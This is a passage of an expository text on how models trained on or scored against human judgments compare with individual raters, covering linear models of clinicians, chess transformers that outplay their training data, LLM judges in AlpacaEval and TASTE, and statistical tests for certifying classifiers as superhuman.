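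Random weights do so well because changing the weights often changes the final ranking very little. For two uncorrelated scores X and Y on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. Dawes calls this a flat maximum, meaning that many sets of weights near the best one give almost the same predictions, as long as no weight has the wrong sign.

Equal weights do better still, for the same reason that a panel beats its typical member. Averaging many random-weight models cancels out the differences between their weights and leaves an equally weighted sum, which correlates more strongly with the outcome than the random models do on average.

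Consistency helps, but Goldberg's result is poor evidence that his models captured clinical expertise, because almost any consistent sum of those 11 scores, with the right signs, would have beaten the average clinician. People contributed more by choosing what to measure. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

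Whether models outperform the people they are based on can also depend on how the researcher scales the data. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very uneven distributions, and reanalysed the same predictions. This time, 72% of the models beat their officers.

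### Fifty years of models of judges

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The published 2008 version counts 249 tasks. On average, people's predictions correlated with the true outcome at 0.55, while the predictions of linear models of the same people correlated with it at 0.64. The average Rₛ was 0.80.

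Here too, the models gained from consistency (about 0.13) and lost from leaving out non-linear judgment (about 0.04). People's inconsistent use of their own weights would give about 0.64 × 0.80, or 0.51, and their non-linear judgment raises this to 0.55. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying averages.

The best linear models reached 0.79, so models of people lost about 0.15 because of their weights. People's weights were close to the best ones in most tasks, which is consistent with the flat maximum. The median of G was 0.91 and the mean was 0.81, so a minority of tasks with badly chosen weights pulled the average down. These averages don't include models with random weights, so we can't use them to work out how much of the 0.64 came from people's knowledge beyond the signs of the weights.

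Karelaia and Hogarth found that models had a larger advantage when the outcome was more predictable, when people were less consistent and when they had less expertise. It was also larger when people received ready-made scores than when they had to work out the relevant facts for themselves. The advantage may be smaller over experts because they follow useful non-linear rules that the model leaves out.

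The models' average advantage of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Many laboratory papers did not report C, so Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero in those cases. With C at zero, the equation guarantees that a model beats any person whose judgments have some validity but are not perfectly consistent. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated the models' accuracy from the original data, and they note that a proper test would use new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews did not correct properly for measurement error or for splitting a continuous outcome into two categories.

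### Chess models trained on weaker players

Goldberg's average model beat the average clinician but not the best one. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked the harder question of whether a model that imitates many people can outperform every one of them, which they called transcendence. They are a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*.

The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each had about 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers gave the models no board, rules or player ratings, and did not train them to win.

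Each model's playing strength was measured over 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. Stockfish's ratings at those levels were estimates from earlier games on Lichess against bots that imitate human players. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable move, from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their limits only at low temperatures. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent scores about 95%. The model limited to players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its limit at any temperature.

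Temperature doesn't change what a model has learned, so the researchers could isolate its effect. They took positions from 100 games and used Stockfish to evaluate the moves that the model limited to 1000 would choose at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's best move | Chose one of its five best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
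| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The gain averaged only about two percentage points per move, though the rating rose by several hundred points. The gain was uneven, and in some positions it was more than five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, so avoiding a few blunders can decide many games.

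### Why low temperature works like a vote

As with preference labels, a perfectly trained model's probabilities match the share of people who choose each option. Suppose that in some chess position, 50% of players choose move A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C.

At temperature 1, the model picks moves at random with those probabilities. This is like choosing a player at random and copying their move, even if it's a mistake, so on average the model plays as well as the average player. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't beat the best player, because an average can't exceed the highest value in it. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position.

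Lowering the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which raises the chance of A from 50% to 66%. At 0.1, the chance is 99.4%. At 0.001, the model practically always plays A, the move that would win a vote among the players. With more than two moves to choose from, the winner may have less than half the votes. *Transcendence* uses a slightly different formula in its proofs, with the same limit as T approaches 0.

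A vote can be more accurate than every voter if the voters make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two players who each choose the right move some of the time but usually make a mistake. Suppose each plays the right move 40% of the time, and otherwise the first plays a bad move X and the second a different bad move Y. Across both players' moves, the right move appears 40% of the time, and X and Y 30% each. A model trained on both players and run at low temperature always plays the right move.

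A model can also outperform a single player who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained only on this player's moves will do so at low temperature. The model of Goldberg's clinician likewise benefits from removing one person's inconsistency.

The vote can still be bad. Zhang and colleagues prove only that a model sampled at low temperature beats the best player if always choosing the most common move would also beat that player. The model also can't count real votes for most positions, because nearly every position in a chess game is new after about 15 moves. It has to combine the choices that players made in similar positions.

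### The players rated up to 1500

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In their view, a player rated 1000 may be a noisy version of a player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 is not just a noisy version of one rated 2000. Stronger players' mistakes may come less from random slips, which a model can remove, and more from gaps in their understanding.

To check this, they measured how widely players' choices were spread in about 3,000 common positions from each dataset. As they had expected, the spread was greatest among players rated up to 1000 and smallest among those rated up to 1500. However, the measure covers mostly openings and endgames, because middle-game positions rarely repeat. It also can't distinguish players making different mistakes from players choosing different but equally good moves.

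Another possible explanation is that a model of this size that plays without being shown the board may not get much beyond 1500, whatever games it trains on. Two of the three models reached about 1500 from quite different data, and the third failed to exceed it. More direct evidence for the role of diversity comes from an artificial task in which five simulated experts made different errors when classifying data. Zhang and colleagues varied how much the experts differed, and the model outperformed the best expert when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low.

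They also found that several language models answered reading questions better at lower temperatures, which shows that the most probable answer is often better than a random draw. Nobody measured how the people who wrote the models' training text would have done on these questions, so the result doesn't show that the models surpassed them.

### Other ways to surpass one's teachers

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish denoising from two other ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They tested all three with made-up facts about fictional people and places, so no model could have learned the answers beforehand. They trained language models on what simulated experts wrote about these facts.

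For denoising, each expert knew a random share of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, drawn separately for each expert. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 spread their errors over many wrong ones, so the right answer was the most common. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

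When raters choose between two AI answers, all the mistaken votes go to the same answer, so the correct answer can't win with a minority of the votes. As in Condorcet's theorem, averaging the raters' choices can make a reward model trained on them more accurate only where raters are right more often than wrong.

The second way is skill selection, in which a model learns each subject mainly from people who know it. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model trained on both may learn law mostly from lawyers. In the experiment, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Abreu and colleagues present this as a way around misconceptions that non-experts share. But they seem to have drawn each expert's false beliefs separately here too, so the experiment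 doesn't directly test how well selection works against a widely shared mistake.

Selection may also have helped the chess models. Players who know an opening well probably play it more often, so they supply more of the moves in its positions. This would improve a model's play even at temperature 1, so the evidence for the voting explanation is the further improvement at lower temperatures.

The third way is skill generalisation, in which a model answers a question that none of its teachers could. Suppose one expert knows where a person was born and another knows which country that place is in. A model that has learned both facts may be able to name the person's country of birth. In the experiment, the model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. When the researchers let it write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right.

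These distinctions affect how to interpret a model's high score. Denoising recovers a correct answer that was already the most common one among the experts, while generalisation produces one that none of them had.

### When most people make the same mistake

If both chess players in the earlier example favoured the same bad move X, they would choose it 60% of the time and the right move 40%. At low temperature, the model would play X every time and be wrong in all such positions, while each player would still be right in 40% of them. The model could therefore regularly fall into a trap, as most players rated under 1000 do. Zhang and colleagues say that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

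Goldberg's figures allow an estimate of how much error the clinicians shared. They all had to spread their ratings in the same way, so the panel's validity should equal the average clinician's validity divided by √((1 + 28r) / 29), where r is the average correlation between two clinicians. Validities of 0.28 and 0.35 imply that r was about 0.63. As a panel grows, the divisor approaches √r, or about 0.79, and validity approaches 0.28 / 0.79, or about 0.35, so adding hundreds more clinicians like these would have raised the panel's validity by less than 0.01.

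The formula based on actual diagnoses, which added three of the test scores and subtracted two others, reached 0.44. Much of the panel's shortfall must come from ways of weighting the scores that the clinicians shared. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about how much some information is worth, a model of them will weight it badly too.

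He also tried to identify the best clinician without using the diagnoses, by looking at how closely each one agreed with the panel, but this did not work. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the panel were about as accurate as the panel. Models of those who agreed less were either much better or much worse, and he could not tell which from the ratings alone.

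## One rater against a panel: crowd workers in AlpacaEval and designers in TASTE

Researchers can't check most chatbot answers against an outcome such as a diagnosis or the result of a chess game, so they usually score an LLM judge against a panel of raters. To learn whether the judge does better than a person, they also have to score single raters against a panel. That comparison is fair only if the panel's majority excludes the vote of the rater being scored.

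### Four votes on each pair

AlpacaEval, which Xuechen Li and seven colleagues released in 2023, ranks chatbots by having an LLM judge compare their answers with those of a reference model. To choose the judge, the developers took about 650 instructions, each with two answers, and collected four votes on each pair from a pool of 16 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

AlpacaEval scored crowd workers by checking whether each vote matched the majority of the other three, and it scored each LLM judge against the same majorities. The image-grading judge described earlier was also scored against a majority, but there was no matching score for human raters.

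On a pair that splits 4–0, every worker matches the majority of the other three, so the workers score 100%. On a 3–1 split, only the dissenter fails to match, so they score 75%. On a 2–2 split, they score zero, because two of the other three workers always chose the opposite answer. A judge that always gives the same answer would score 50% on that pair.

The 4–0 votes offset this apparent unfairness to the workers. Four people flipping coins would split 4–0 on 12.5% of pairs, 3–1 on 50% and 2–2 on 37.5%. Their score would be 12.5% + 0.75 × 50% = 50%, the same as for a judge that flips coins.

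| Judge | Matches the held-out majority | Bias | Variance | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | 28.4 | 14.6 | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 32.3 | 8.2 | 79% |
| GPT-4, an earlier prompt | 66.4% | 30.2 | 19.3 | 60% |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% | 0 | 34.3 | 64% |
| Claude | 65.3% | 32.4 | 18.5 | 66% |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | 37.8 | 0 | 100% |
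| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 39.4 | 34.1 | 59% |

GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt predicted the majority better than a typical worker did. It cost $13.60 per thousand pairs, against $300 for the workers, and took about 24 minutes instead of ten hours. The developers concluded that it was "better than humans on all the considered metrics", meaning agreement, price and time. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the scoring problem is the same for newer models.

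The lead in agreement is 3.5 percentage points, measured on about 650 pairs. Ruling out chance would require a formal test such as the alternative annotator test, which compares a model with each rater in turn.

### Why GPT-4 matches the majority more often

The bias and variance columns are both error rates. To measure a judge's bias, the developers ran it four times on each pair and counted how often its majority answer differed from that of the four workers. To measure variance, they counted how often one run differed from the majority of the other three. They note that they use both terms more loosely than is usual in statistics.

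GPT-4's usual choice differed from the workers' majority on 28.4% of pairs. Its choice in a single run differed on 30.8%, so inconsistency between runs added only 2.4 points of disagreement. The developers ran it at temperature 0 and shuffled the order of the two answers, so most of the remaining variation probably came from the order.

All of the workers' error is in the variance column. Their 34.3% is 100% minus 65.7%, and their bias is zero because the developers compare the workers' majority with itself.

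Claude and Llama 3 show how much consistency can affect a score. Their usual answers differed from the workers' majority almost equally often, on 32.4% and 32.3% of pairs. But Llama 3 departed from its usual answer less than half as often as Claude did, and it scored 67.5% against Claude's 65.3%. A single worker scored lower than Llama 3 and slightly higher than Claude. ChatGPT scored only 57.3%. Its runs disagreed with one another about as much as the workers did, but it also had the highest bias.

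GPT-4 therefore gained in much the same way as Goldberg's models of clinicians, by applying one reasonable standard consistently. AlpacaFarm, an earlier project by the same developers, simulated human raters by mixing several models and prompts and adding random label noise. The developers removed that variation for AlpacaEval because they wanted reproducible results.

However, the variance figures for people and models are not quite comparable. A model's variance measures how often it departs from its own usual answer, while the workers' variance measures how often different people disagree. If a single worker had judged each pair four times, that worker would probably have had a variance below 34.3 and a bias above zero. Some of the apparent human inconsistency in the table may therefore be steady differences in taste between workers.

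### How many workers a judge is worth

One way to express a judge's score is to ask how large a panel of people would be needed to match it. Suppose, as before, that every worker has the same chance h of being right on every pair, with independent errors. A majority of three is then right with probability M = h²(3 − 2h), and one worker matches the majority of three others with probability

h × M + (1 − h) × (1 − M)

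This equals 65.7% when h is 73.8%. M is then 83.0%, which is the ceiling.

A judge that is right with probability x matches the panel with probability 0.83x + 0.17(1 − x). GPT-4 matched the panel 69.2% of the time, which implies that it was right about 79% of the time.

| Source of the answer | Implied chance of being right | Matches the majority of three workers |
|---|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | 68.5% | 62.2% |
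| One worker | 73.8% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4, one run | 79.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4, majority of four runs | 82.7% | 71.6% |
| Majority of three other workers | 83.0% | 71.8% |
| Judge that is always right | 100% | 83.0% |

On these assumptions, one run of GPT-4 is more accurate than one worker and less accurate than a majority of three. Comparing it with a panel of two wouldn't place it more exactly, because two workers who settle their disagreements by coin toss are right no more often than one. The majority of four GPT-4 runs is almost exactly as accurate as a majority of three workers. The four-run majority has a bias of 28.4, and a second human panel would have a bias of about 28.2 against the first, although AlpacaEval's table gives humans a bias of zero.

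The result depends on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that workers split evenly on 60% of pairs and that 91% of them favour the same answer on the rest. One worker would still match the majority of three others 65.7% of the time, but a majority of three other workers would score only 68.3%. No judge, including a larger panel, could be expected to score above 69.1%, which is about what GPT-4 scored (69.2%).

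About 30% of pairs should split 4–0 if all pairs are equally hard, and about 35% should in the mixed case. The developers released the individual votes, so anyone can check which case fits the data better.

### A shared liking for long answers

The rule "pick the longer answer" matched the majority of three workers 62.2% of the time, only 3.5 points less than a single worker did. If length were unrelated to the workers' choices, the rule would have matched 50% of the time.

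Longer answers may be better, since they often contain more information. But the developers suspected that their human labels were biased, and observed that the workers often favoured style over factual accuracy. If workers like long answers even when those answers are wrong, length leads them to make the same errors.

The table above gives the length rule a 68.5% chance of being right, which is clearly too high if length is unrelated to correctness. The formula goes wrong because it assumes that a judge's mistakes are independent of the panel's, so a judge that shares the panel's mistakes gets credit for them.

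To see how much this could matter, suppose the longer answer is correct in half the pairs, and workers are right 82.5% of the time when the longer answer is correct and 61.9% when the shorter one is. A majority of three workers is then right 91.9% and 67.5% of the time, respectively. One worker matches the majority of three others on 65.7% of pairs, and the length rule matches it on 62.2%, just as AlpacaEval reports. Yet workers are right 72% of the time and the length rule only 50%.

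In this example, two quite different judges would both score 69.2%:

- One picks the longer answer 68% of the time, as GPT-4 did. It is right 93% of the time when the longer answer is correct and 57% when the shorter one is, which averages 75%. It is ahead of the workers by about three points, where the earlier calculation gave GPT-4 a lead of five.
- The other picks the longer answer 75% of the time. It is right 97% of the time when the longer answer is correct and 47% when the shorter one is. It averages 72%, so it is right no more often than a worker.

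The second judge appears to beat the workers only because it follows their preference for length more faithfully than they do.

But a preference for longer answers can't fully explain GPT-4's score. With the earlier prompt, it picked the longer answer 60% of the time, less often than the workers did, and still scored slightly above them. The developers also ranked nine chatbots by GPT-4's choices, by the length rule and by human votes. GPT-4's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, compared with 0.27 for the length rule. The developers note that nine chatbots are too few for a precise figure, but the gap is large.

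The developers also didn't choose the judge with the highest agreement. Another GPT-4 prompt matched the workers 69.8% of the time but picked the longer answer in 73% of cases. They changed the prompt to reduce this preference, which lowered agreement by 0.6 points. This change would have been a mistake if the workers' majority were the truth. The developers call the labels "ground truth human annotations" on AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard*, but they warn in the project's documentation that 16 crowd workers don't represent everyone's preferences.

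Length remained a problem in the second version of AlpacaEval, which used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A model that won 50% of comparisons with the reference won 64% when asked for as much detail as possible and 23% when asked to be concise. AlpacaEval's developers later added a statistical correction that estimates what each win rate would be if both answers were equally long. After this correction, the rankings agreed more closely with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare chatbots.

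### Designers who vote on their own majority

For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional graphic designers to judge AI-generated posters, logos and other designs. The designers worked in two groups of five. For each brief, they compared the outputs of four image models in pairs, on one of nine criteria such as typography, colour harmony or overall preference. Each criterion had 80 briefs and each brief had six pairs, which gave 4,320 pairs with five votes each.

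The designers often disagreed. They split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

Zhu and colleagues measured how well a single designer predicts the group, so that they could compare models with that figure. They describe the measure as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but their formula divides the number of votes for the winning design by five. A 3–2 pair therefore scores 60%, because three of the five designers voted with the majority. This compares each designer with the majority of all five, including their own vote (the self-inclusive majority). The average score is 74.1%.

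Leaving out a designer's own vote changes the result on 3–2 pairs. Each of the three designers in the majority faces a 2–2 tie among the others, which counts as half a match. Each of the two dissenters faces a 3–1 majority for the other design. The average is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 5, or 30%. The result on 4–1 pairs stays the same, because most of the other designers still agree with each of the four in the majority.

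| Votes on the pair | Share of pairs | Own vote counted | Majority of the other four | One other designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| Five people flipping coins | – | 68.75% | 50% | 50% |

In TASTE, a designer matches the majority of the other four 60.2% of the time, and two designers agree with each other 57.6% of the time. The pairwise figure fits the average rank correlation of 0.152 between designers across the nine criteria, since (1 + 0.152) / 2 = 0.576.

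The professionals' 74.1% is misleading because it is only about five points above what five people would score by flipping coins, shown in the last row of the table. Five coin flips split 5–0 on 2 of 32 possible outcomes, 4–1 on 10 and 3–2 on 20. If each person's own vote counts toward the majority, their average agreement with it is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6) / 32, or 68.75%.

Zhu and colleagues report 0.625 as the average for random raters. This seems to be a slip, because 0.625 is 20/32, the chance of a 3–2 split. The probabilities in their appendix give an average of 0.6875. The error makes the designers' agreement look further from chance than it is, but separate tests on the full distribution of votes still show clearly that the designers weren't choosing at random.

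### How well a model could predict the designers

Zhu and colleagues treat 74.1% as a ceiling for models that imitate a designer. They also calculate a limit of 76.7% by assuming that a perfect model would match every 5–0 and 4–1 majority but only half of the 3–2 ones. They warn that any score above 78% would be suspect and might mean that test data had leaked into training.

Neither figure is a ceiling on the expected score on the target. That ceiling depends on how all possible designers would split on each pair, and five votes give only a rough estimate of the split, since two quite different populations could produce about the same votes.

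If 70% of designers preferred the same design in each pair, panels of five would split 5–0 on about 17% of pairs, 4–1 on 39% and 3–2 on 44%, which is close to the actual votes. A model that always picked the design more popular among all designers would match the panel's majority 84% of the time. It would match 70% of the 3–2 majorities, because even a narrow vote usually goes to the more popular design.

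In the other population, designers split evenly on 54% of pairs, and on each of the remaining pairs 79% of designers favour the same design. This population reproduces the actual splits almost exactly. A perfect predictor of the majority would score only about 70% in it.

In the second population, a perfect model would score four points below the 74.1% that an ordinary designer gets with their own vote counted. A model has no vote in the panel, so it doesn't get that advantage. But in the first population, a model could legitimately score 80% and still arouse suspicion.

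A model scored against all five designers should be compared with a sixth designer. In these two populations, a sixth designer would match the majority of the five between 61% and 64% of the time.

### Ready-made and trained models on TASTE

Zhu and colleagues tested nine existing systems. They prompted six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to choose the better design. The other three systems score images for quality or predicted appeal. All nine systems agreed with the majority of five designers between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The best was HPSv2.1, trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images.

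The best of these systems predicted the group's preference 7 to 9 points less accurately than a sixth designer would. The comparison with 74.1% makes this gap look like 20 points.

The six vision-language models lost most of their accuracy to inconsistency. Zhu and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders and gave half credit when the choice depended on the order. On 77.5% of pairs, the smallest Qwen model changed its choice when the order was reversed. On the other 22.5%, it matched the majority 63% of the time, so its accuracy was about 0.775 × 0.5 + 0.225 × 0.63, or 53%. In AlpacaEval, by contrast, GPT-4 had gained on the crowd workers by being more consistent than they were.

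Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how such models commit to an answer rather than what they see in the images. But the models may just have been consistent on the easiest pairs. Larger Qwen models were consistent much more often, yet their accuracy on consistent pairs fell and their total barely changed, as we would expect if they were also committing to answers on harder pairs.

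Zhu and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the designers' individual votes, using image and text features from an existing model that they left unchanged. A version that scored each design separately reached 58.3% on validation data, and a version that processed both designs together reached 61.1%. They report that the better version scored about 13 points below the single-designer figure.

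Most of this gap comes from counting the designers' own votes in the majority. The network scored 65.3% on 5–0 pairs, 60.0% on 4–1 pairs and 60.2% on 3–2 pairs. From these figures, it can be scored in the same way as the designers, by leaving out one vote. This never changes the majority on 5–0 and 4–1 pairs. On 3–2 pairs, it creates a tie three times out of five, so the network's score there becomes 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 60.2%, or 54.1%. Over all pairs, the network scores about 58.2% against the majority of four, about 2 points below a designer's 60.2%.

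The network's 35-point deficit on unanimous pairs exaggerates how far it trails a designer, because the five designers match their own 5–0 majority by definition. Some 5–0 votes are partly luck, and in the two populations above, a sixth designer would match such a majority only 69 to 73% of the time.

Even the 2-point gap is uncertain. The network's score comes from the validation data that the researchers used to compare several designs, so it may partly reflect a lucky choice of design, while the figure for designers covers the whole dataset. If the network predicts slightly less accurately than one designer, it is also well short of what an ideal model could achieve.

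### Whether the designers' majority removes noise

A model that predicted this majority perfectly would not necessarily have better taste than a single designer. That depends on why the designers disagreed. To investigate this, Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles, in which most designers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If five people ranked at random, about 21% of briefs would produce a cycle. The actual rates ranged from 6% to 15% across the nine criteria, and the difference from 21% was statistically significant on four of them.

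TASTE argues that groups of designers with opposing tastes would have produced more cycles than chance. It concludes that the designers share a weak common preference with individual noise on top, so predicting the majority would mean filtering out that noise.

The low rates don't rule out opposing groups, though. Suppose three of the five designers always like bold designs and the other two always like restrained ones. The three would win every vote, their ranking would become the majority ranking, and there would be no cycles. A model that learned the majority's choices would have learned one group's taste.

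The data show some evidence of lasting differences between designers. In one group of five, the same designer belonged to the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria. In the other group, one designer did so on three of the four. Such a designer might be careless or have unusual but steady taste. Zhu and colleagues suggest a second round of rating for these designers. Having them judge the same pairs twice would help distinguish carelessness from unusual taste.

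### A judge compared with sixteen managers

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge another language model's advice on business decisions. To validate the judge, they asked 16 practising managers to rate the advice for ten scenarios. The managers and the judge scored it from 1 to 5 on four criteria, such as how well it could be put into practice, which made 40 scores each.

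The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average scores, while the average correlation across the 120 possible pairs of managers was only 0.158. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the judge follows the experts' overall opinion more consistently than any single expert follows another. That isn't true of every pair, since one pair's scores correlated at 0.88. More importantly, they compare the judge's agreement with an average of 16 people to a manager's agreement with one person.

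The correlation formula given earlier supplies a fairer baseline. If any two managers correlate at 0.158, one manager should correlate with the average of the other 15 at

0.158 / √((1 + 14 × 0.158) / 15) ≈ 0.34

For a seventeenth manager compared with all 16, the figure is also about 0.34. The change of target therefore accounts for about a third of the judge's apparent lead, which shrinks from 0.56 to 0.37. The baseline is approximate because the formula assumes that every pair of managers correlates equally and wasn't designed for rank correlations.

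The judge still predicted the average much better than a typical manager did. Under the same assumptions, it would take the average of 11 or 12 managers to do as well, correlating with the average of 16 others at about 0.715. A judge that perfectly predicted the average of all possible managers would reach about 0.87.

The estimate of 11 or 12 managers rests on very little data. If the 40 scores were independent, the usual 95% interval around 0.715 would run from about 0.52 to 0.84. The judge would be equivalent to three managers at the lower end and more than 80 at the upper end. The scores aren't independent, because they come from only ten scenarios and good advice probably scores well on several criteria at once, so the true uncertainty is larger.

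The managers' agreement may also be low because they gave almost everything high marks, with an average of 4.58 out of 5. When most scores are 4 or 5, small differences in how generous a manager felt about each answer can determine the ranking. The correlation between managers could therefore be close to zero even if they all thought the advice was good.

The judge gave much lower scores, averaging 3.53, and only 57.5% of them were within one point of the managers' average. A correlation does not reflect this difference, because subtracting a point from every score leaves the order unchanged. If a company accepted only advice that scored at least 4, replacing the managers with the judge could reverse many decisions, even if the two rankings agreed closely.

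## Statistical tests for claiming that a model outperforms human raters

Scoring a model and a single rater against the same panel shows which predicts the panel better, but not which is right more often. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, try to answer the second question without knowing the right answers. They calculate an upper bound on the average rater's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, and certify the model as superhuman if its lower bound is above the rater's upper bound.

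A model that the test certifies as "superhuman" is right more often than the average rater, but it may still be worse than the best one. The test requires every item to have a correct label, even if nobody knows what it is.

### The highest accuracy that raters could have

Suppose that one rater is right on a share a of the items and another on a share b.

1. Two raters who are both right give the same label, so they agree at least as often as they are both right.
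2. If the two raters' errors were independent, both would be right with probability a × b. Xu and colleagues assume that a rater is at least as likely to be right when the other one is, so the true probability is a × b or higher.
3. Agreement between two raters is therefore at least a × b. Averaged over all pairs, including each rater paired with themselves, a × b equals the square of the raters' average accuracy. Mean agreement is therefore at least that square.
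4. Average accuracy is therefore at most the square root of mean agreement.

For raters who are right 80% of the time with independent errors, agreement is 68% and the limit is √0.68, or 82.5%. The limit is a little too high because the calculation ignores the times when two raters agree on a wrong label.

The assumption in step 2 is plausible, because most raters get the easy items right and struggle with the hard ones. It also makes little difference, because two raters with accuracies a and b are both right, and so agree, on at least a fraction a + b − 1 of the items, no matter how their errors are related. Average accuracy therefore can't exceed (1 + mean agreement) / 2, which is 84% when mean agreement is 68%.

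Pairing raters with themselves raises the limit, because a rater always agrees with themselves. The effect is larger in a small panel, where these pairs make up more of the total (a fifth in a panel of five). Xu and colleagues therefore report a second, lower limit that excludes these pairs, and prove that the two limits converge as the panel grows. The lower limit is also safe when different people from a large pool label each item, because every label on an item then has the same chance of being right.

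### The lowest accuracy that the model could have

Xu and colleagues use the model's agreement with the aggregated label, usually the majority vote, as a lower bound on the model's accuracy. When the majority is right, agreeing with it is the same as being correct, so agreement and accuracy can differ only on items where the majority is wrong. The bound holds if the model gives the correct label on these items at least as often as it gives the majority's wrong one, which Xu and colleagues assume.

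Suppose the majority is right on 90 items out of 100, and the model matches it on 85 of those and on 4 of the other 10, for an agreement of 89%. If the assumption holds, the model is right on at least 4 of the 10 items the majority gets wrong, so its accuracy is at least 89%. But if the model repeated 8 of the majority's 10 mistakes and got the other 2 items right, its agreement would be 93% and its accuracy only 87%.

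Xu and colleagues call this assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it. But a model trained on human labels doesn't guess at random where people go wrong, because its training labels contain these mistakes.

### Images with known answers

To check the method, Xu and colleagues generated 100 images for each of two tasks. Each image contained 20 to 40 coloured shapes. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had to name the most common colour out of three, or the most common shape out of five. This could be hard to see, as in one image with 15 blue objects, 14 red and 11 yellow.

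The workers were right 83.6% of the time on colours and 54.2% on shapes. These figures rose to 85.0% and 58.6% when another worker was right, as the first assumption requires. If the answers were spread evenly over the options, the kappa values imply that pairs of workers agreed about 74% of the time on colours and 39% on shapes. This would give limits of about 86% and 62%, both above the workers' true accuracy.

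For each task, the researchers also trained a weaker image-recognition model on 128 generated images and a stronger one on 512. When the workers' majority was wrong about the colour, both models were always right. When it was wrong about the shape, the weaker model was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. The stronger model exceeded both human limits once the panel had more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes. The weaker colour model was only slightly better than the workers and never clearly exceeded the limit.

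These results support the second assumption only in an easy case. The models learned to find and count objects in generated images, not to copy the workers' answers, so they were unlikely to share the workers' mistakes. There were also few mistakes to check. The percentages for shapes match 11 and 17 correct answers out of 19.

### Film reviews and pairs of sentences

Xu and colleagues then applied the test to two public datasets without known answers. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. Three raters scored the sentiment of each sentence, and their average score determines whether it is labelled positive or negative. In SNLI, raters read a sentence and decide whether a second sentence is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the first. Five raters judged each pair, and the majority vote is the label.

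| Dataset | Limit on raters' accuracy | Model | Matches the aggregated label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.9% or 96.0% | BERT-large | 94.9% | None |
| SST-2 | 93.9% or 96.0% | StructBERT | 97.1% | 0.62 |
| SNLI | 87.9% or 90.4% | OpenAI's first GPT | 89.9% | 0.93 |
| SNLI | 87.9% or 90.4% | SemBERT | 91.9% | 0.9999 |

The higher limit in each case includes the raters' agreement with themselves. On a version of the film data with five sentiment grades, the best model matched 59.1% of the labels. This was below both human limits, 66.0% and 79.0%, so the test did not certify that the model outperformed human raters.

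These models all date from about 2018 to 2020 and are now only of historical interest. They were specialised for such tasks and were much smaller than today's language models.

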